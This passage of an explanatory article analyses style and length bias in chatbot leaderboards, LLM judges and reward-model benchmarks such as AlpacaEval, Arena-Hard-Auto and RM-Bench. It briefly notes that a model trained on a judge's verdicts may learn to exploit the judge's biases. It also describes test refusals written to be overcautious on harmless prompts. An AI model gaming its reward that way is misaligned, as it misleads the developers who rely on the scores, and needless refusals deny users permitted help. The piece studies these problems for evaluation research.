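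### Comparing the rankings with benchmarks

If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking might be expected to agree better with tests that have right and wrong answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw ranking and both adjusted rankings with the Epoch index and six individual benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics, puzzles and programming. They matched models only when the exact version appeared in both places, and excluded any benchmark with fewer than ten matches. The entries below are rank correlations:

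| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting fixed | All features fixed | Formatting fixed minus raw (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
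| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

Fixing the formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, but every interval includes zero, so the true change could be nil or a small improvement. (The FrontierMath interval ends exactly at zero.)

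All seven correlations dropped, but the drops aren't independent. Every row uses the same two rankings and many of the same models, so a few models that fell in the ranking because of their formatting could lower several correlations at once. The chance of seven separate coin tosses all landing the same way, about 1 in 64, therefore doesn't apply here.

The rows with ten to seventeen models provide very little information, because a single model's position can change the correlation substantially. If ten models are ranked exactly as a benchmark ranks them, moving one from second place to seventh lowers the correlation by 0.18. With 38 models, the same move lowers it by 0.003. The two larger comparisons are more informative, and they make it unlikely that holding formatting fixed brings this arena's ranking much closer to measured capability. On the Epoch index, the upper end of the interval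 is a gain of 0.054.

The comparison leaves out the models that moved most on the live page, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, because neither had a matching entry in the Epoch index. Including both could have made the result look better for style control.

The full adjustment did worse on six of the seven benchmarks. On the Epoch index it lowered the correlation by 0.081 (interval −0.199 to 0.005). The interval barely includes zero, so this is closer to a clear loss, and it fits the suspicion that controlling for vocabulary removes something useful.

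Even with hundreds of models, this test couldn't settle whether formatting sways voters unfairly. If bold type didn't help readers but won votes anyway, and the most capable models used the most bold, removing its effect would make the ranking agree less with benchmarks. Removing the effect could also make the ranking agree more with benchmarks even though bold really helped readers, if weak models used it most. Benchmarks also don't test whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone, which voters may reasonably care about.

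Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with those of Arena. Holding formatting fixed raised the correlation slightly in all four comparisons, though again every interval includes zero. The two largest gains, 0.040 and 0.072, came from comparisons with Arena's style-controlled rankings. Two rankings that both remove the effect of formatting could easily become more alike without either becoming more accurate.

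### Publishing both rankings

Style control may have removed a bias in favour of the Mistral models, or it may have taken away points they had earned with well-organised answers. It may have done both, and Zilinskas and colleagues see no way to tell how much of each without an experiment that changes the formatting but not the content.

They advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and to state what the adjustment removes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranks about the same in both, so its position doesn't depend on how one regards formatting, whereas GPT-5.3's position depends on it heavily.

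Compar:IA's leaderboard has a switch for changing between the two rankings. The default ranking lists GPT-5.3 first, and a visitor who doesn't use the switch may never learn that the model would be 47th without the adjustment.

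## Adjusting for length when a language model is the judge

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chat models without human voters. Its designers picked 805 prompts to represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. The tested model answers each prompt, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so the baseline scores 50%.

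The designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not adjust for length, because the data they analysed showed a similar bias in people. Once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, a developer could gain many points just by asking a model for more detail. Dubois and colleagues designed the length-controlled version to remove that advantage.

### The regression and its three terms

The regression predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline:

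q(y = 1) = logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m,b × tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / std(len(z_m) − len(z_b)) ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, x is the prompt, and z_m and z_b are their answers. The outcome y is 1 when the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the two models.

In the length term, φ_m,b is the length coefficient, and the hyperbolic tangent keeps very large differences from counting much more than large ones.

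The instruction term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. If GPT-4 Turbo writes good code but dull short stories, most models will do better against it on stories. γ_x measures this effect for each prompt, and ψ_m − ψ_b describes how closely the tested model follows the pattern. If the tested model's stories are also much longer than the baseline's, a regression without the instruction term would attribute some of its wins on stories to length.

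Dubois and colleagues first fit all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, to estimate γ_x for every prompt. They then fit each model separately, which leaves only three numbers to estimate per model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

To get the adjusted win rate, they ask what the regression predicts when both answers are equally long. The difference in length is then zero, and so is its hyperbolic tangent, which removes the whole length term:

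adjusted win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

The length-adjusted score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if model A scores 40% against model B, then B scores 60% against A.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.5, φ_m,b = 0.6 and ψ_m − ψ_b = 1, and the standard deviation of the length differences is 400 tokens. Two of its prompts might look like this:

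| Prompt | γ_x | Extra tokens | Length term | Predicted win rate | With length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function | −1 | 400 | 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46 | 26% | 18% |
| Write a short story | 1 | 800 | 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.58 | 75% | 62% |

For the function, the log-odds are −0.5 + 0.46 − 1 = −1.04, which gives a 26% chance of winning. Without the length term, they are −1.5, which gives 18%. Removing the length term lowers the average win rate over the two prompts from 50% to 40%. The story's lead in length is twice the function's, but its length term is only 0.12 larger.

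### What differs from Arena's adjustment

Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, but AlpacaEval compares each model only with the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and gives each its own coefficient. The adjustment can therefore treat useful detail and padding differently, but it sometimes penalizes useful detail more. Suppose two models both write more than GPT-4 Turbo. One adds worked steps that the judge likes, and the other repeats itself, which doesn't affect the judge's preference. The first model gets the larger length coefficient and therefore the larger deduction.

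The fixed baseline also determines what "equal length" means. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 324 words on these prompts, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). A model that usually writes 150 words gets a predicted score for answers about twice as long, which it may rarely write.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval has no terms for markdown, but Dubois and colleagues point out that an analyst could add terms for other features, such as lists, in the same way as for length.

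The adjustment changed some models' win rates substantially. GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-4.

### Telling a model to be brief or detailed

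Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking six models either for as much detail as possible or for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: normal | Raw: brief | Adjusted: detailed | Adjusted: normal | Adjusted: brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
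| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied by 41 points depending on the instruction before adjusting for length, and by 10 points after. For Mixtral, the adjustment removed almost all of the variation.

The improvement was smaller for Claude 2.1, whose win rates spanned 15 percentage points before the adjustment and 12 after it. Percentage points understate the change, because a low win rate has little room to fall. Asking for detail instead of brevity multiplied Claude's odds of winning by 3.2 before the adjustment and by 2.0 after it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the factor fell from 6.1 to 1.5. A developer could still inflate Claude's win rate by asking for longer answers, unless the brief answers really were worse.

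### Is agreement with Arena good evidence?

The other main test was agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena was 0.94 before the adjustment and 0.98 after it. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, so it could be due to chance.

Arena had no style control at the time, and its voters also tended to choose longer answers. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that voters may respond to surface features. Closer agreement with Arena's ranking therefore can't establish that the adjusted win rate measures quality.

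The rise in agreement does suggest, though, that the judge gave more credit for length than the voters did, as Saito and colleagues had found for GPT-4 in 2023. If both had given equal credit, removing it from only one of the two rankings would probably have lowered the agreement. Part of the reason may be that some developers tuned their models to AlpacaEval, including developers of the open RLHF-trained models that lost the most places.

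Agreement with the raw Arena ranking is a poor guide to how much credit for length to remove, because an adjustment that left the judge with exactly the voters' length bias would match that ranking best.

Comparing AlpacaEval with an Arena ranking that also controls for style would be a better test. Li and colleagues come close to this with 20 leading models. The entries below are rank correlations:

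| Benchmark | Arena, English, raw | Arena, hard English prompts, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.919 | 0.881 |
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto with style control | – | 0.986 |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval agreed less with the style-controlled ranking than with the raw one. This counts slightly against the benchmark, but the style-controlled ranking also uses harder prompts, while AlpacaEval's are fairly simple. Its correlation with raw Arena is also lower here than the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues found, probably because this comparison includes only leading models and omits weak ones, which are easy to rank.

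Without style control on either side, Arena-Hard-Auto already had a correlation of 0.967 with Arena's ranking on hard prompts, so the 0.986 in the last row is only slightly higher. As with the French rankings, some of the extra agreement may come simply from applying the same adjustment to both sides.

### Attempts to game the adjusted score

A developer who knows the formula can try to exploit it, as Dubois and colleagues did with answers from GPT-4. They cut every answer to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model then wins whenever its answer is about as long as the baseline's and loses whenever it is short. A regression fitted to this data attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

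The raw win rate of these damaged answers was 3.7%, but adjusting for length raised it to 25.9%. To counter the trick, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards. This lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. The penalty had almost no effect on ordinary models.

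A less destructive method is to look for the length that scores highest. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits. They then gave it a limit for each AlpacaEval prompt and tried scaling all the limits by different factors. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the factor. At the best setting, the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a stronger model.

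The researchers regard this as evidence that developers can still manipulate the adjusted score. Six points is enough to matter on a leaderboard, but some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality. An answer cut to a few dozen words often contains less information, and a score that didn't fall would not reflect that loss.

"Following Length Constraints in Instructions" questions whether a prompt has a correct length at all. "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the tennis player, could call for two sentences or several pages. The paper therefore states a word limit in the prompt and counts any answer that exceeds it as a loss. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49% of the time and won 29% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it 10% of the time and won 39%. The limit makes clear how long an answer should be, but the score then depends heavily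 on whether a model can count words.

Researchers also began to use the adjusted win rate to measure progress in training. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) used a new training method to raise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 51.7%. Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model, had scored about 40%. The small model probably learned to write what the judge likes in ways other than length, though it may also have become very good at simple prompts. Developers can game LLM judges in ways that a length term does not detect.

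### Other ways to adjust a judge's scores

Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler corrections. One computes the win rate separately for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and for prompts where it is shorter, then averages the two. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Arena, but they were easy to game. The truncation trick raised a model's score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression. If a model's answers are almost never longer than the baseline's, the few prompts where they are longer determine half of its score.

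The other correction divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It did surprisingly well, with a correlation of 0.96 and a gain of only 3.6 points from truncation. But it was somewhat more sensitive than the regression to requests for brief or detailed answers, and the result is no longer a true win rate.

*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, adds a length penalty to its judge's scores. It evaluates 40 models and reports very strong correlations with human judgments, but these are evidence for the benchmark as a whole, not the penalty in particular.

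Arena-Hard-Auto is closer to Arena's method. Its judge generates its own answer to each of the 500 prompts before comparing the two given answers, and it sees every pair in both orders. The benchmark's style control adjusts for the same four features as Arena's, but measures markdown by density. Unlike AlpacaEval, it uses the same style coefficients for every model.

Li and colleagues' test with detailed answers shows a drawback of sharing the coefficients. They gave the instruction to three models. For Llama-3.1-70B, style control removed the nine points it had gained. The other two had gained much less:

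| Model | Tokens, normal to detailed | Raw score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 729 to 1,035 | 78.6 to 80.0 | 75.5 to 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 323 to 416 | 23.1 to 25.6 | 33.2 to 28.9 |

The judge gave these two models little credit for the extra detail, but style control deducted for it anyway, and both ended up more than four points below their normal scores. A separate length coefficient for each model might have avoided this. Asking for detail may also have made their content worse.

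Across all the models Li and colleagues tested, style control reduced the correlation between score and average answer length from 0.36 to 0.19. Some correlation should remain if better models also explain more.

### Do judge scores track anything concrete?

Adjusting for length is worthwhile only if the rest of the judge's verdict is informative. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested this by comparing scores on Arena-Hard-Auto with scores on SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing benchmarks with known correct answers. It contains 152,380 test items and has separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

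They looked in particular at direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They applied it to versions of Llama-3-8B that had already learned to follow instructions from three different datasets:

| First training dataset | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 to 12.4 | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 |
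| Magpie | 18.0 to 40.8 | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 to 13.8 | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 |

The judge's score rose every time, and more than doubled for two models, while world knowledge fell slightly. The changes in instruction following were all within the margins of error. Safety improved by five points for the Magpie model, whose judge score also rose the most, so the judge's score wasn't completely unrelated to the other measures. But someone who saw only that score would have greatly overestimated the improvement. The judge's scores come from Arena-Hard-Auto's standard settings, apparently without style control. Using style control might have removed part of the gain.

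Feuer and colleagues also edited the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

The judge penalized factual errors very little, but the edits differed in size, since adding one false statement leaves most of an answer intact and making it sarcastic changes every sentence. Shortening the answers may also have removed useful explanation, even though the rewriting model was told to keep every factual claim. Comparing answers with one, three and five errors would better show how heavily the judge penalizes them.

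In another experiment, judges scored each answer on five criteria and gave it an overall score. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges implicitly put style and completeness first. However, each judge produced all of its own scores, so it may have decided which answer it preferred and then given that answer a high mark for style. Editing the answers gives better evidence because it changes the text itself.

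The comparison of published leaderboards is the weakest part of the argument. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two benchmarks with known answers. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at only 0.68 and 0.65 with the same benchmarks, so much of the disagreement may come from what people value in an answer rather than from a fault in the judge.

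### Newer judges

Research on newer judges suggests that a correction for length alone leaves out a large bias. *Judging the Judges* tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs with the same content, one answer in markdown and the other in plain prose. It also tested them on 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other without new facts. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one:

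| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges preferred markdown more strongly than length. Out of fifty pairs, Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. On 25 other pairs, where the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favour padding can recognise when extra length adds something useful.

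Two people also compared 30 of the markdown pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is large. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. This is easy to do, but it leaves most of the bias in place.

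*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer and 55% of the time when it is shorter has a length bias of 25 points. The paper also finds that a test set can hide a related bias towards answers that seem more informative. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the test pairs, judges were right more than 65% of the time overall. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy dropped to slightly above chance.

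These preferences matter more when developers use the judge for training. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of giving better answers. The direction of length bias can also differ between judges, and *BiasScope* (2026) defines it as a preference for either longer or shorter answers regardless of quality. AlpacaEval's regression can handle both, since a judge that favored shorter answers would produce negative coefficients.

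Researchers still use some of the older benchmarks. In April 2026, *Judging the Judges* named AlpacaEval and MT-Bench among the major ones and took 400 of its test comparisons from MT-Bench. It is less clear how many developers still rank new models with AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto or WildBench. AlpacaEval's baseline dates from November 2023, and by mid-2024 GPT-4o already had an adjusted win rate of 57.5% against it. Most current models would probably win nearly every comparison, so their win rates would differ little.

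## Scoring reward models on the same content in three styles

RM-Bench, the benchmark with the short and long accounts of Schrödinger's cat, tests whether reward models favour length or markdown over correctness.

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark partly in response to RewardBench, an older test of reward models. RewardBench usually pairs a correct answer from a strong language model with an incorrect one from a weak model. A reward model can do well on such pairs just by favouring the strong model's style, regardless of content.

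### Where the answers come from

RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of its answers, the incorrect ones included.

For chat, Liu and colleagues took factual questions from AlpacaEval, had GPT-4o answer them, and then had it insert a mistake into each answer. They gave it 23 examples of such mistakes, including the statement that the human knee has three cruciate ligaments. Annotators checked that the original answer was right and the altered one wrong, and the researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed.

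The researchers did not need to plant mistakes in the mathematics and code answers. GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and they kept one attempt that succeeded and one that failed. They dropped any problem that GPT-4o always or never solved. They checked the mathematics against known answers and the code with unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected output.

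In the safety domain, 157 prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as asking how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct answer helps and the incorrect one refuses. GPT-4o wrote both, with instructions to be overcautious in the refusals. The other 284 prompts ask for something harmful, so the correct answer is a refusal. GPT-4o wrote these refusals, but an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers. A reward model could again tell the answers apart by who wrote them, though this cue is hardly necessary because a refusal and a plan for a bank robbery differ in almost every sentence.

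GPT-4o then rewrote each detailed markdown answer as a plain-text version and a concise one, so each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers.

### Nine comparisons per prompt

The reward model scores all six answers, and the benchmark compares each correct answer with each incorrect one. A comparison counts as a success if the correct answer gets the higher score.

Take an invented reward model whose log-odds of success depend on two things. Correctness is worth 1 unit, and each step up in style, from concise to detailed or from detailed to markdown, is worth 0.8. When both answers have the same style, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. When the correct answer is concise and the incorrect one has markdown, the log-odds are 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which gives 35%. The full table is:

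| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: concise | 73% | 55% | 35% |
| Correct: detailed | 86% | 73% | 55% |
| Correct: markdown | 93% | 86% | 73% |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the richer style. Here it is 88%. Normal accuracy is the average along the diagonal, 73%, and Hard accuracy is the average above it, 48%.

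Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in the 2024 results, scored 89.0, 74.7 and 46.6. The invented model's scores are within two points of all three. Skywork therefore behaved roughly as if one step up in style counted four-fifths as much as being correct, and two steps counted more than being correct.

Liu and colleagues point out that 46.6% is worse than random guessing. Skywork could still have some ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The invented model also falls below 50%, although correctness improves its odds by the same factor in every cell.

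RM-Bench ranks reward models by the average of the three accuracies, but this average hardly reflects the bias. Removing the invented model's preference for style completely would make all three accuracies 73%, which would raise the average by only three points, from 70%. The gap between Easy and Hard is much more informative, because it would shrink from 40 points to zero.

### The 2024 results

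Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Thirteen of the top twenty had a Hard accuracy below 50%. These are five of the twenty-odd that scored best or are interesting for another reason:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 |
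| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA | 56.3 | 60.8 | 59.2 |

SOLAR is a chat model trained with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Such a model can still score an answer by comparing the answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under a reference model, usually the version before training. SOLAR was 12 points more accurate on Hard than on Easy, so it favoured the plainer answers. A ranking by Hard accuracy would put SOLAR near the top, although it was seven points behind Skywork when the styles matched. The Mistral model has almost no preference for either style but is less accurate than Skywork.

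The benchmark also includes four reward models that Liu and colleagues use to compare training data. All have 13 billion parameters, and each learned from 60,000 preference pairs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Nectar | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 |

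The reward model trained on Arena votes was barely better than chance when the styles matched, and it chose the plainer correct answer only 15.5% of the time. In terms of the invented example, correctness was worth less than 0.2 and a step up in style about 1.5. This suggests it learned much more about style than about accuracy from the early Arena votes. But most mistakes in RM-Bench are small and appear in otherwise good GPT-4o answers, while Arena voters were comparing models that could differ a great deal. The reward model may have learned from those votes to recognise larger mistakes that this benchmark doesn't contain.

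### What the averages hide

The overall scores weight the four domains equally, but a reward model's accuracy can differ greatly between them. Skywork's Hard accuracy was 34% in chat, 28% in mathematics and 31% in code. Its average of 46.6% implies about 93% in safety, where correct and incorrect answers are easy to tell apart.

So the earlier estimate that a step up in style was worth four-fifths as much as correctness doesn't describe any one domain well. In chat, the scores fit a value of about 1.4 for correctness and 1.6 for each step up in style, so a single step outweighed correctness.

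Bias can even reverse between domains:

| Reward model | Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Chat | 92.4 | 73.4 | 23.7 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Mathematics | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| Trained on Nectar | Chat | 74.5 | 48.1 | 15.9 |
| Trained on Nectar | Mathematics | 32.1 | 47.8 | 63.6 |

The Nectar model strongly prefers the richer style in chat and the plainer one in mathematics. These preferences partly cancel when all domains are combined, so its overall Easy accuracy is only 16 points above its Hard accuracy. Applying a single length penalty to its scores would help in chat but do harm in mathematics.

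### Is the content really the same?

A step up in style also means something different in each domain. These are the average lengths of the correct answers, in tokens:

| Domain | Prompts | Concise | Detailed, plain text | Detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503 | 628 | 664 |

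(Liu and colleagues also give the number of chat prompts as 183, and their detailed chat scores fit that number. Scores in later work fit 129, so the released benchmark is probably the smaller one.)

In chat, the detailed answer is almost nine times as long as the concise one. A summary that short can't keep everything, so the two answers also differ greatly in content. In code, the detailed answer is only a quarter longer.

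Removing markdown was supposed to leave the content unchanged. It shortened code answers by 5%, which the missing symbols could explain, but it shortened safety answers by 55%. The printed examples suggest that the safety answers also lost content. The markdown version of a refusal recommends contacting the bank or setting up two-factor authentication, and the plain version omits most of this advice.

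The hardest comparisons to interpret are between a correct one-sentence answer and a page-long answer with one mistake. One of the 23 examples that taught GPT-4o to insert errors is a recipe for tomatoes and eggs in which pepper replaces the salt. Someone who wants to cook the dish may well prefer this full recipe to a correct summary, but RM-Bench would count that choice as a failure. Such a choice is easier to call a failure when the mistake affects the main point of the answer, as with quantum entanglement and the cat.

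Length affects even Normal accuracy in chat. The incorrect detailed answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones, which slightly lowers the score of a reward model that favours longer answers.

The rewriting itself may also affect the scores. The markdown answers are GPT-4o's originals, while the plain ones were rewritten once and the concise ones twice. Some plain versions read like lists with the bullets removed. One about the game Battlefield 3 contains the phrase "First, Air Strikes. Using Jets, fly a jet". A reward model could give such an answer a lower score because it is clumsy, which would look like a preference for markdown.

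Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RM-Bench covers only length and markdown. One reward model they tested strongly preferred code without any explanation, but their three styles can't reveal this. They also recognise that relying on GPT-4o could favour a reward model built on it, though they tested no such model.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a narrower test that avoids some of these problems. The test uses school mathematics questions, whose answers can be shortened or lengthened and stay correct. A language model expands the correct answers, and the paper compares how often a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one when the correct answer is concise and when it is verbose. Under this test, the score may vary with length, but verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. That standard is easier to defend than complete indifference to length,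 though it applies best to questions with one definite answer.

### Do the scores predict how a trained model behaves?

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because developers use reward models to train chat models. Liu and colleagues tested whether higher RM-Bench scores go with better chat models, using the four reward models trained on different data. They measured how much the chat models trained with each one improved on benchmarks for mathematics, code and safety. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and these improvements was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07. For RewardBench scores, it was 0.21, with a p-value of 0.51.

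This is weak evidence that RM-Bench is the better predictor. Both p-values match a sample of twelve points, presumably four reward models in three domains. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.04 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.55 and about −0.41 to 0.70 for the correlation of 0.21, so the true correlations could easily be equal or in the opposite order. The points also aren't independent, because each reward model appears three times.

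Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. They argue that code answers tend to share a style, which is reasonable, but using a different measure for code gave them some freedom to improve the fit. They warn that the relation may not hold for chat models built on a different base model or trained with a different method.

Among the same reward models, those with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced chat models that lost less of their Arena-Hard-Auto score when the benchmark controlled for style. This fits the idea that chat models learn a reward model's style preferences, but the comparison included only four chat models.

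### Removing the bias

By 2026 researchers were using RM-Bench to measure attempts at removing style bias from existing reward models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had a language model write 500 answers in markdown and in plain text. They looked for internal features of a reward model that respond to the markdown and switched off ten of them during scoring. These are the accuracies before and after, for six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B:

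| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 to 83.9 | 74.9 to 74.1 | 47.3 to 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 to 81.1 | 73.4 to 71.2 | 47.5 to 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 to 78.3 | 73.7 to 73.0 | 53.7 to 61.0 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 to 81.3 | 73.3 to 71.8 | 51.0 to 54.4 |
| Instruct-RM | 90.7 to 87.1 | 75.8 to 75.1 | 43.8 to 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B RM | 91.9 to 86.4 | 73.8 to 73.6 | 33.9 to 44.2 |

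Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. The fall in Easy accuracy is mostly desirable. In the invented example, removing the reward model's preference for style would lower its Easy accuracy from 88% to 73%, because the correct answer's appearance would no longer help it. Normal accuracy should stay the same, and it fell by only a point. After the change, Easy accuracy was still 17 to 42 points above Hard accuracy, so much of the bias remained.

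Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average internal difference between markdown and plain answers. For Skywork, this raised Hard accuracy to 81.5%, far above anything in the 2024 results, but Easy accuracy fell to 20.8% and Normal accuracy to 54.0%. The edited model could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones and mostly preferred plain answers, so Hard accuracy alone would have made the edit look like a great success.

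*Patterning in Practice* changes the training data instead. It estimates how each preference pair affects the reward model's performance on RM-Bench, gives helpful pairs more weight, and retrains the model. For a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Normal accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1% and Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 percentage points to 17.

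The weights here were chosen using RM-Bench, so it is no longer an independent test. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. A variant with separate targets for each domain raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3, so it looks somewhat overfitted to RM-Bench.

The overall RM-Bench score also hid a failure, staying nearly level while accuracy collapsed on the alarming but harmless safety prompts. *Patterning in Practice* traces most of this collapse to a small group of training pairs. It also reports that Hard accuracy varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points across five training runs on the unmodified data, so a difference of a point or two between reward models means little.

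*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for length consistently raised Hard accuracy and lowered Easy accuracy, but its own method slightly lowered Hard accuracy for one of its reward models.

### Pairs from real votes

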